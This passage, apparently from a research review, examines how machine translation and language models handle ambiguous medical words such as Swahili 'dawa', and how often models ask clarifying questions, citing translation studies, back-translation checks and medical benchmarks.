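A model that back-translates its own work might also repeat its mistakes in reverse and so hide them. To check for this, the researchers had different models do the back-translation, and the average score barely changed. They also compared the four models' translations and found them very similar. They argue that if one model were making systematic errors, its translations would differ from the others'.

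That argument applies to mistakes peculiar to one model, not to merged words. If a language has one ordinary word for two things, all four models will probably use it, and their agreement shows only that the word is ordinary. If all four translate "the blue tablet" into Vietnamese with *xanh*, which can mean blue or green, a patient with one tablet of each color still can't tell which is meant.

Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that their scores could miss an invented dose or a "do not take" translated as "take". They suggest that requiring human review may reduce access for speakers of languages with few translators, but say their data can't justify relaxing that requirement.

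### Medical answers in Hausa, Swahili and Zulu

Many people skip translation and ask a chatbot in their own language. The model can then misinterpret the question, make a medical error or write an unclear reply.

In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis and put them to six AI models in both English and Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria. One question concerned a child with malaria who couldn't drink, and another concerned a tuberculosis patient who felt well after two months and wanted to stop treatment, which can lead to drug-resistant disease. Five of the models were small enough to run on ordinary computers without an internet connection, and two of those had extra medical training. The sixth was a frontier model, accessed through Google's Gemini service. Two fluent Hausa speakers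 independently scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for correct to −1 for actively harmful.

| | Local models | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, English | 1.57 | 2.00 |
| Average score, Hausa | −0.03 | 1.75 |
| Harmful answers, English | 5% | 0% |
| Harmful answers, Hausa | 38% | 0% |

The 38% depends on what counts as harm. The two raters disagreed about 22 answers, nearly all of them garbled or evasive replies to an emergency. One rater called these harmful because the person got no urgent advice, while the other judged only the reply's content. The researchers decided to count a reply as harmful if it failed to give urgent advice in an emergency, but not to count gibberish as harmful otherwise, and the figure fell to 25%. At either figure, these small models are far too unreliable in Hausa for anyone to trust their best guess. Medical training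 didn't help, perhaps because it was in English.

The frontier model's clean record is weak evidence because it rests on so few answers. The raters scored 128 answers, and five local models answering 24 questions each would account for 120 of them. That leaves eight for the frontier model, some of whose calls failed, and probably only four of the eight were in Hausa. Four good answers suggest that Hausa itself isn't the obstacle, but they are too few to show that harmful answers are rare.

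One question asked about *agbo*, a traditional remedy. The name is Yoruba, not Hausa, and some replies suggest that the models didn't know what it meant. *Agbo* isn't a merged word, but a wrong answer might mean only that a model had misread the question, so the researchers had to treat the item as a weaker test of medical judgement.

*HealMed* (2026), a larger test, gives firmer evidence about leading models. It has 1,000 medical items in each of nine languages, and two medical experts reviewed every translated item. On the multiple-choice and similar questions, the five leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored between 79% and 84% on average in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. That was 2 to 5.5 percentage points below their scores in languages with more text online. None of the nine other models scored above 60% in the three languages. Across all 14 models, accuracy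 was an average of 15 points lower in Swahili than in English, and 29 points lower in Zulu.

Ten of the models also wrote free-form answers, which another model graded. In Swahili, half of the answers had problems with medical terms and 17% scored low for safety. In Zulu, the figures were 64% and 23%. Eight of the ten were not leading commercial models, and they made these averages worse. GPT-5.4 did about as well in the three lower-resource languages as in the others.

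*HealMed* also shows how translation can distort a test. The experts rated the machine-translated questions 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy before correcting them. Their corrections still changed the models' scores on multiple-choice and similar questions by an average of about 4 to 6 points, up or down, in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Some errors that look like a model's ignorance may therefore come from badly translated questions.

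### Rare drug names in ancient Greek

Galen, a Greek physician of the second century, wrote a great deal about drugs. Some of his work has never appeared in English, which makes it a hard test for machine translation. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had 2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini translate ten passages from a theoretical work and ten from a book of drug recipes. At least two specialists marked the errors in each translation and agreed on how serious they were.

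The 30 translations from the theoretical work contained five critical errors. The 30 from the recipe book contained 57, and 43 of those came from two passages. In these two, around 40% of the words were rare in or missing from a large collection of mostly literary Greek, about twice the share in the other recipe passages. The models most often made mistakes with the names of minerals and plants. Some of these names are obscure even to specialists, but many have a clear English equivalent.

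The failures barely lowered the scores from COMET, a widely used program for rating translations. The specialists gave ChatGPT's translation of one of the two passages 0 out of 100, but COMET gave it 73, close to its average of 76 for the whole recipe book.

The book's Greek title contains *pharmakon*, which could mean either medicine or poison. The study doesn't report how the models translated it. They may well have had little trouble, because the word is common and the errors tended to occur around rare ones. Zainaldin and colleagues suggest using word frequency to decide which passages an expert should check. This is an easy and sensible way to catch errors like the ones they found, but it would miss common merged words such as *dawa* and *xanh*.

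They also suggest telling models to keep an uncertain term in the original language and add a best guess in brackets, much like the gloss proposed earlier for *intoxicado*.

### What the error rates leave out

Most of these studies test translation from English, so they can show what happens when a model writes a merged word for a patient to read, but not what happens when a patient writes one and a doctor reads the translation. The Ramirez case involved translation into English, as does a message about *malungo*. A model might translate perfectly from English into Chichewa and still turn every *malungo* into "malaria" when translating into English.

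Reviewers can also miss a merger because they know what the text is supposed to say. The translators in the study by Wu and colleagues could see the English, and someone who has just read "the blue tablet" will naturally take *xanh* to mean blue. The volunteers who explained Google's translations in English were more likely to reveal a second meaning, but each would still normally give only one.

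*Comprehension of medication-related information translated from Japanese to Southeast Asian Languages* (Ako, Sugawara and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in Hiroshima that used Google Translate to put Japanese information about three medicines into Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Burmese. The researchers tested 24 native speakers on the translations. Most understood how to take the cough medicine and the anti-nausea drug. The third medicine was loxoprofen, a painkiller to take only when symptoms appear. Five of the seven Indonesian speakers chose that answer, but only one of the five Burmese speakers did, and six of the seven Vietnamese speakers chose "other".

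The questions may have caused some of the mistakes, since the researchers also translated those by machine and warn that the answer options may have misled people. Still, the Indonesian readers rated the translations as easy to understand and then made more mistakes than the other groups about what the first two drugs did and how to take them. Readers' ratings of how clear a translation is are evidently a poor measure of whether they understood it.

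Few of the studies sort errors by cause, and none counts those caused by merged words separately. An overall error rate therefore can't show whether a best guess about *dawa* is safe.

### How back-translation misses a merged word

People who can't read a translation often check it by back-translation. Suppose a supplier sends a Tanzanian farmer two bottles, one of worming medicine for goats and one of insecticide, along with a note about the medicine. In this invented example, the first line is the supplier's English, the second is the Swahili and the third is the back-translation:

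> Add 10 ml of the medicine to each bucket of water.  
> Weka mililita 10 za dawa kwenye kila ndoo ya maji.  
> Add 10 ml of the medicine to each bucket of water.

The check looks perfect, but the farmer has two bottles of *dawa*, and he mixes both with water in a bucket. The English word ruled out the insecticide, but *dawa* covers both products. When the software translated *dawa* back into English, it chose the most common equivalent, which happened to be the supplier's original word, so the back-translation restored information that the Swahili had lost.

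The result is different if the note is about the other bottle:

| English original | Swahili | Back in English | What the supplier sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| the medicine | *dawa* | the medicine | No problem, though the farmer may pick either bottle |
| the insecticide | *dawa* | the medicine | A mismatch, which reveals the merger |
| the insecticide | *dawa ya kuua wadudu* | the insecticide | No problem, and the farmer knows which bottle |

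Back-translation therefore catches this kind of merger only when the writer meant the less common reading. Using a different model to translate back doesn't help if it defaults to the same reading. Repeating the check helps only a little. If the software translates *dawa* as "medicine" 95% of the time, ten back-translations would all give "medicine" 60% of the time.

It would be better to ask a model, or preferably a Swahili speaker, what else *dawa* could refer to. The supplier could then use a fuller name for the medicine, *dawa ya minyoo ya mbuzi*, "worm medicine for goats".

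### What helps doctors judge a translation

Despite this weakness, back-translation catches many other errors. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) showed 28 sentences from real discharge instructions, along with Google's Chinese translations, to 65 doctors in the United States who could not read Chinese. For each sentence, the doctors decided whether to give the translation to a patient and said how confident they were.

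They first did this without help. Then 35 of them saw a back-translation of each sentence, and the other 30 saw a *quality estimate*, a computer's rating of a translation, made without a correct version for comparison. It rated each translation as keeping all, most or only some of the meaning. Three doctors who read both languages had already decided which translations were adequate and how much harm each could do.

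The quality estimates improved the doctors' decisions overall, on a measure that rewards confidence when they are right and penalises it when they are wrong. Back-translation made no clear difference on that measure, but it was much better at exposing dangerous errors:

| Subject of the sentence | Possible harm | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
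| Epilepsy medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Draining fluid from a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |

The quality estimates misled doctors partly because some were too high. Of the nine translations that could do moderate harm or worse, the computer rated two as fully consistent with the English. But doctors with back-translations were worse at judging the good translations, so the garbled English may have made them more suspicious of every translation. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining quality estimates with back-translations.

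They chose some of the sentences because they contained words with several meanings, but they don't report separate results for those sentences. "Bridge" may be one of these words. The epilepsy sentence recommended a week of "clonazepam bridge", meaning a short course of the drug to cover a gap in treatment. Someone who read the Chinese translated this part back into English as "Clonazepam-am-bridge". If the software used the Chinese word for a structure across a river, that word would come back as "bridge" and look correct. The doctors probably rejected the translation because the rest of it was garbled too. Today's models write much cleaner sentences, so doctors may no longer have garbled text to alert them to a mistake.

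A quality estimate would probably miss the problem in the supplier's note for another reason. *Dawa* is a correct translation of "medicine", so a program that checks only whether the Swahili matches the English would not lower its score. Someone would notice the problem only by considering what else in the farmer's shed the word could refer to.

### Checking a translation with questions

A doctor may also want to know which part of a translation is wrong. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, have a model check a translation by asking questions about it:

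1. The model picks out the facts in the English original and writes questions about them, such as "How many times a day should you take it?"
2. It answers each question from the original.
3. The software translates the foreign text back into English, and the model answers the same questions from that.
4. If the two sets of answers differ, the translation may be wrong, and the questions show the user where.

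The researchers tried this on medical translations from English into five languages in which professionals had already marked the errors. When they used the answers to accept or reject each translation, AskQE's decisions matched the professionals' 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% for the best of the other automatic methods. AskQE was still wrong about roughly one translation in four.

AskQE has the same blind spot as back-translation. For the supplier's note, it might ask, "What should you add to each bucket?" and get the answer "10 ml of the medicine" both times. Ki and colleagues expect that good translation software will rarely hide an error when translating back, and will at worst add new errors that make the check too cautious. This is reasonable for a wrong number or a missing phrase, but it fails for *dawa*, even with better software, because "medicine" is a good translation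 of the word.

Having the model answer from the foreign text would avoid translating it back. The researchers tried this, and it was worse at telling critical errors from minor ones, though a stronger model might narrow the gap. The model would also need different questions, such as "Could a reader think this means the insecticide?" That question would expose the problem, but the model can ask it only if it already suspects that *dawa* can mean either medicine or insecticide.

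### Readers who can't check

Patients usually have none of these tools. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington coped without them. The visitors had to help a Spanish-speaking character find something she had lost. They read four of her messages in Spanish, each with an English translation, and for each one chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant. The researchers had put errors into two of the translations.

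In one message, the character says that she stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which describes a patch of the museum floor. The English translation was "Write letters and signs of many languages", which fits a wall of sticky notes better. Visitors who spoke little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture more often when translations were misleading like this one, but the errors made no clear difference to their confidence. Visitors who spoke no Spanish didn't notice even odd English such as "bristle instrument" for a string instrument.

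Xiao and colleagues conclude that these visitors relied on the translations because they had no other information and no way to judge the translations' accuracy, not because they particularly trusted them. A patient alone at home with a translated leaflet is in much the same position but has more at stake.

The visitors also learned after each choice whether it was right, and those misled by an error became slightly less willing to use the tool again. But a farmer who puts the wrong *dawa* in the goats' water finds out only when the animals fall ill. Visitors who spoke Spanish well caught the errors, but a neighbour who speaks both English and Swahili could read the supplier's note and see nothing wrong.

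## Whether language models notice the ambiguity and ask

When a parent says their child has drunk *dawa*, the model must notice that the word has two meanings and then decide to ask which one the parent means. Recent experiments suggest that models often flag possible ambiguity when told to look for it, but seldom raise it on their own. Most of these experiments use English trivia questions, so they provide only indirect evidence about words for medicines and illnesses.

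### Spotting ambiguity but answering anyway

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions that people had typed into Google. Human annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions of the film.

Each model did two tasks. In one, it judged whether each question was ambiguous. In the other, it answered the question, and a second model checked whether the reply contained an answer, a clarifying question or both. Five of the models did as follows:

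| Model | Ambiguous questions it judged ambiguous | Clear questions it judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |

Eight of the ten models recognised roughly 60–80% of the ambiguous questions. In the answering task, seven models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it asked slightly more often about clear questions (5.4%) than about ambiguous ones.

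The models' recognition is also weaker than the first column suggests, because most of them judged many clear questions ambiguous too. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 messages an assistant receives are ambiguous, and GPT-4o asks whenever it judges a message ambiguous. It would ask about eight of those ten and about 613 of the clear ones. Some of those 613 might deserve a question, since the annotators could have missed a second interpretation, but GPT-4o also judged 65% of questions ambiguous after the annotators had rewritten them to remove the ambiguity. A developer therefore can't fix the problem just by having the model ask whenever it thinks a message is ambiguous.

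Background information made the models ask even less. With Wikipedia passages added to the prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification on 2.4% of ambiguous questions, down from 4.9%, and GPT-4o stopped asking altogether. GPT-4o also recognised only 62% of ambiguous questions as ambiguous, down from 80%, perhaps because the passages made the questions look answerable. A clinic's chatbot that looks up documents before it replies could have the same problem. If a mother writes *malungo* and the chatbot retrieves a leaflet about malaria, it may be less likely to ask whether anyone has tested the child's blood.

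Su and Cardie also compared the reasons that models and people gave for calling a question ambiguous. The models too often cited names shared by several people or things, and too rarely cited unclear scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. A broad word for an illness also leaves its scope unclear, so its ambiguity may be harder for a model to notice than that of a word with two separate senses.

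### Newer models still answer first

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. The paper describes its two Claude models as 3.5 versions, but one table lists 4.5 versions. Dutta and colleagues tested two models from 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without telling them that a question might be ambiguous. A simulated user corrected the model whenever it made a wrong assumption.

On factual questions, Claude Opus 4.6 made an average of 0.88 wrong assumptions per conversation and GPT-5.4 made 0.81, although the average question left only about 1.3 points for the user to clarify. Both models rarely asked needless questions because they rarely asked any questions at all. Only 30.5% of Claude's conversations and 31.8% of GPT's contained no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions.

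On ambiguous database requests, GPT-5.4 was hardly any better at finding out what the user wanted without a correction than Phi-4, a much weaker model from 2024. The share of clean conversations was 36.0% for GPT-5.4 and 34.8% for Phi-4, although GPT-5.4 produced far more correct database queries in the end.

The models often chose the best-known interpretation, such as the American version of something when the user meant the British one. If they treat merged words the same way, they will tend to read *dawa* as medicine. The simulated user could see when an answer was wrong and say so, but a parent who is told the dose for the wrong *dawa* may never know the model misunderstood.

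### Does training reward the direct answer?

Su and Cardie blame the way developers train models. Developers commonly reward a model based on people's ratings of its replies. If raters prefer an answer over a clarifying question, the model learns to answer even when it can recognise the ambiguity.

This is plausible, but the researchers didn't train any models to test it. Another possible cause is the prompt in their answering task, which asked for a direct answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 2026 models also answered first when the prompt didn't mention ambiguity. Baan and colleagues likewise found that, by default, six models asked for clarification or declined to answer on only 3% of questions.

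GPT-5.4 asked much more often when it was told to clarify, so it could ask but didn't by default. This fits the explanation based on rewards, but it also fits a simpler one, that the model treats a trivia question as a request for a fact because that is usually what people want. A fair test would train two copies of the same model, rewarding one for its immediate reply and the other for how the whole conversation turns out, then compare how often each asks for clarification.

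### Sampling ten answers before replying

Baan and colleagues propose a method that needs no training. They call it *belief-augmented generation*, because it shows a model a sample of its own possible answers as a picture of what it believes. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the user's question ten separate times.
2. The software puts the question and all ten answers into a new prompt, with instructions for comparing them.
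3. If the answers largely agree, the model replies directly. If they assume different meanings of the question, it asks which one the user intends. If they contradict each other on the facts, it abstains, which means telling the user that it doesn't know.
4. If the user replies to a clarifying question, the model samples ten new answers and then either answers or abstains.

One question in the test was "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" Merry Clayton sang on the recording and Lisa Fischer sang on tour. If some of the ten answers mention the recording and others mention the tour, the model has good reason to ask. Similarly, if half of a model's answers about a boy who is *intoxicado* are about food poisoning and half are about an overdose, it should ask what he ate or took.

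The researchers tried three versions of the prompt on six models, using 1,832 questions and a simulated user. Every version made every model more accurate than ordinary answering did. With the best version for each model, accuracy rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points.

That figure excludes the questions on which a model abstained, so it can rise without any more correct answers. If a model gets 33 of 100 questions right and abstains on 45 that it would have got wrong, its accuracy rises from 33% to 60%. The small model Qwen3-8B improved by about that much, from 33.1% to 60.2%, and abstaining accounted for most of the gain. The gain also depended heavily on the prompt's wording, since another version raised accuracy to only 40.8%.

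For the strongest model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, including its ten sampled answers in the prompt added little. Its accuracy rose from 59.1% to 67.4% when the prompt told it that it could ask or abstain, and to at most 69.8% when the prompt also included those answers.

#### Invented ambiguity

The method often asks for clarification of questions that aren't ambiguous. When Gemini used its sampled answers, 64% of the questions it chose to clarify were ambiguous. That isn't much better than choosing at random, since more than half of the questions in the set were ambiguous. When Gemini used the instructions alone, the figure was 77%.

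Models sometimes treat their own lack of knowledge as ambiguity in the question. If a model doesn't know who played a character, its ten answers may name several actors. It may then wrongly infer that the film has several versions and ask which one the user means. Baan and colleagues point out that asking is still arguably better than giving a wrong answer, but it could confuse the user.

The same mistake could waste time in a medical conversation. Suppose a model doesn't know the right dose of a syrup and its ten answers give different figures. It might ask the parent which strength they have, even though the manufacturer makes only one. The parent would search the bottle for a detail that doesn't exist, when the model should have said it didn't know the dose and suggested asking a pharmacist.

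### Meanings the model doesn't know

A model can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real ambiguity because it knows only one of the meanings. Tang and colleagues distinguish *world ambiguity*, the number of correct answers a question allows, from *model ambiguity*, the number of those answers that a particular model knows. In their *Jungle Book* example, a model that knows only one of the films has no reason to ask which one the user means. Larger models knew more of the correct answers, but even the strongest one tested fell well short of knowing them all.

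This could be dangerous in a language with little text online. Suppose a model has seen the Aymara word *ḳulʸa*, which can mean medicine or poison, only where it meant medicine. It will translate the word as "medicine" in all ten sampled answers, and under belief-augmented generation it will reply directly because the answers agree. Sampling a hundred answers instead of ten would only make the model look more certain.

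Sampling can also miss a rare meaning that the model does know, as in the earlier example of the parent's bottle. Dutta and colleagues tested a method in which the model asks a clarifying question when eight simulated interpretations disagree enough. On factual questions, GPT-5.4 had slightly fewer clean conversations with this method than with no method (29.6% against 31.8%).

Asking the model directly for every possible meaning may work better than sampling its answers repeatedly. Tang and colleagues compared sampling GPT-5.5's answers 50 times with asking it once to list all plausible answers. They scored each set with F1, which rewards including the right answers and leaving out wrong ones. On their most carefully checked questions, the single list scored 68.5 and the 50 samples scored 61.8. The list also scored higher on the other two datasets. A prompt such as "List everything this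 word can refer to" may therefore bring up a rare meaning that the model knows but seldom uses. If the model never learned the meaning, the developer needs a dictionary or a speaker of the language.

The researchers' own method, CircleClar, checks each answer in such a list. The model rewrites the question so that only that answer fits, then answers the new question several times. CircleClar keeps the original answer if the model reliably gives it again. The method produced the best set of answers in seven of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

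In Tang and colleagues' method, the model then abstains if it has no answers, replies if it has one and asks if it has several. On this test, belief-augmented generation usually did little better than always making the same choice, even though the test uses their own definition of when to ask, which suits their method.

The rule would also be unsafe for merged words. A model may recognise that *dawa* can mean a medicine or a pesticide, but be able to answer "how much?" only for the medicine. Because it has only one answer, the rule would have it give the medicine's usual dose. The researchers acknowledge that their count leaves out meanings that a model can recognise but can't answer, which are the most important ones when a parent asks about a dose.

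A model can sometimes ask a useful question without knowing a word's second meaning. If it asks what the label says before giving any dose, it can find out that the product is a pesticide, even if it has only seen the word used for medicines. It asks because the message is about a dose, so it doesn't have to notice anything unusual about the word.

### Medical tests of whether models ask

The main public test of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. Seeking context is one of the skills it covers, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations in 49 languages. The model being tested writes the next reply in each conversation, and GPT-4.1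 grades it against criteria that doctors wrote for that conversation.

OpenAI has since added HealthBench Professional, which concentrates on difficult clinical conversations. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for two recent models on this test and on HealthBench Hard, a harder part of the original, both with step-by-step reasoning switched off:

| Model | Hard | Hard, adjusted for length | Professional | Professional, adjusted for length |
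|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 67.9 | 57.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 62.4 | 59.1 |

These aren't the latest models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a section on HealthBench. A score near 40 doesn't mean that most of a reply is bad. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (2026) graded HealthBench's own ideal answers on the full test, and they scored only about 47. On the Professional test, doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

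None of these figures measures how often a model asks when it should, because each also reflects accuracy, clarity and much else. Length affects the scores too, since a long reply can meet more of the doctors' criteria than one short question can. The length adjustment treats 2,000 characters as neutral, so on HealthBench Hard it would add about 14 points to the score of a 200-character question. A brief question's score may therefore depend partly on a formula that doesn't measure whether the question was useful. The model also writes only one reply, so the test can't show how it would use the user's answer.

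OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Doctors wrote replies to typical health conversations, and a separate panel of doctors compared them with replies from several models, reviewing 3,500 replies in all. The panel found that GPT-5.5 Instant failed to ask for necessary context less often than older models or the doctors who wrote replies. This suggests that newer models ask more in medical conversations than about trivia.

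The result is encouraging, but the announcement's text gives no rates, and OpenAI was judging its own product. Doctors may also ask fewer questions in a single written reply than they would with a patient in the room. A model can ask about symptoms or medical history more often than a doctor does without ever asking what *dawa* refers to.

HealthBench includes many languages, but an overall score can't show whether a model asks as readily in Swahili as in English. Nobody seems to have published a test of that. Models could well be worse at asking in some languages, given how much their accuracy on medical questions falls in some of them.

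*ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tests longer conversations. Its types of ambiguity include words with several meanings, and some of its users change the subject instead of answering. A similar test in Chichewa could show whether a model keeps asking about a child's danger signs when the mother replies about something else.

### People often guess too

People don't always ask about ambiguous language either. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations between pairs of people playing the building game Minecraft. In each pair, an architect who could see a target structure described it to a builder, who placed the blocks.

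Annotators marked 40 phrases that could refer to more than one thing, such as "the red end" when a structure had two. Only one of these came close to being the subject of a later clarifying question. The annotators counted 182 questions from the builders, but these were typically about missing details of the task, such as "what color blocks?" The builders also often placed the blocks first and then asked "like that?"

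In one conversation, the architect referred to "the previous one", and the human builder guessed the wrong block and had to redo the work. A model given the same instruction asked which of two blocks the architect meant. Llama 3.3, the largest model in the study, asked a relevant question about five of the 16 ambiguous phrases that referred to objects in the game, while the human builders asked about none. But the researchers had told the models that they must ask a question if an instruction might be unclear, and they hadn't told the builders to do this.

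The builders' habit made sense because they could quickly undo a mistake, and because the exact meaning of many of the ambiguous phrases, such as "that's perfect", didn't matter. A parent can't undo a dose of pesticide, so people's behaviour in a game is a poor guide to when a model should ask about medicine. It does show that asking about every ambiguous phrase would be unnatural.

### Teaching models to ask better questions

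Human conversations may also be a poor source of training examples. Baan and colleagues cite research suggesting that the questions people ask may not be the ones that best resolve a model's uncertainty. They also describe work that trains a model on questions it perceives as ambiguous. This could make the model act on its existing uncertainty, but it would leave out any meaning the model hasn't learned.

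Tang and colleagues mention another method, which trains a model with simulated later turns of the conversation. This could correct the reward that Su and Cardie criticize. People who rate only the next message may prefer a confident answer over a clarifying question, but if they also see the later turns, they can credit the question for a better result.

The clearest figures on useful and needless questions come from changing the prompt, without any training. Dutta and colleagues produced the more detailed prompt mentioned earlier by having GitHub's Copilot tool look for recurring mistakes in GPT-5.4's conversations and write guidance to prevent them. The table gives the share of clean conversations with that guidance, with the plain instruction to ask, and with neither:

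| Prompt | Factual questions | Database requests | Chart requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 31.8% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Ask about any ambiguity | 24.6% | 17.4% | 29.6% |
| Tuned guidance | 39.5% | 44.8% | 32.0% |

The tuned guidance was best on all three tasks, while the plain instruction made conversations worse on two of them. Common faults included asking users to confirm something the model had already understood, and splitting a settled point into ever finer ones. Most conversations under the tuned guidance still contained at least one fault. On factual topics, it also raised the weighted count of irrelevant questions per conversation from 0.02 to 0.11, compared with 0.91 under the plain instruction. The guidance was tuned on conversations from the same three datasets as the test, so it might do less well on other subjects.

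Training a model to ask about merged words would raise another problem, because the dangerous meaning is often rare. Suppose a developer trains a model on messages like the parent's, in which the bottle holds pesticide 3% of the time. If the penalty is 20 points for any wrong guess and 2 points for a question, always guessing "medicine" loses an average of only 0.6 points per message, and the model will learn not to ask. If the penalty for mistaking a pesticide for a medicine is 1,000 points, as in the earlier example, always guessing "medicine" loses an average of 30 points per message, and training strongly favors asking.
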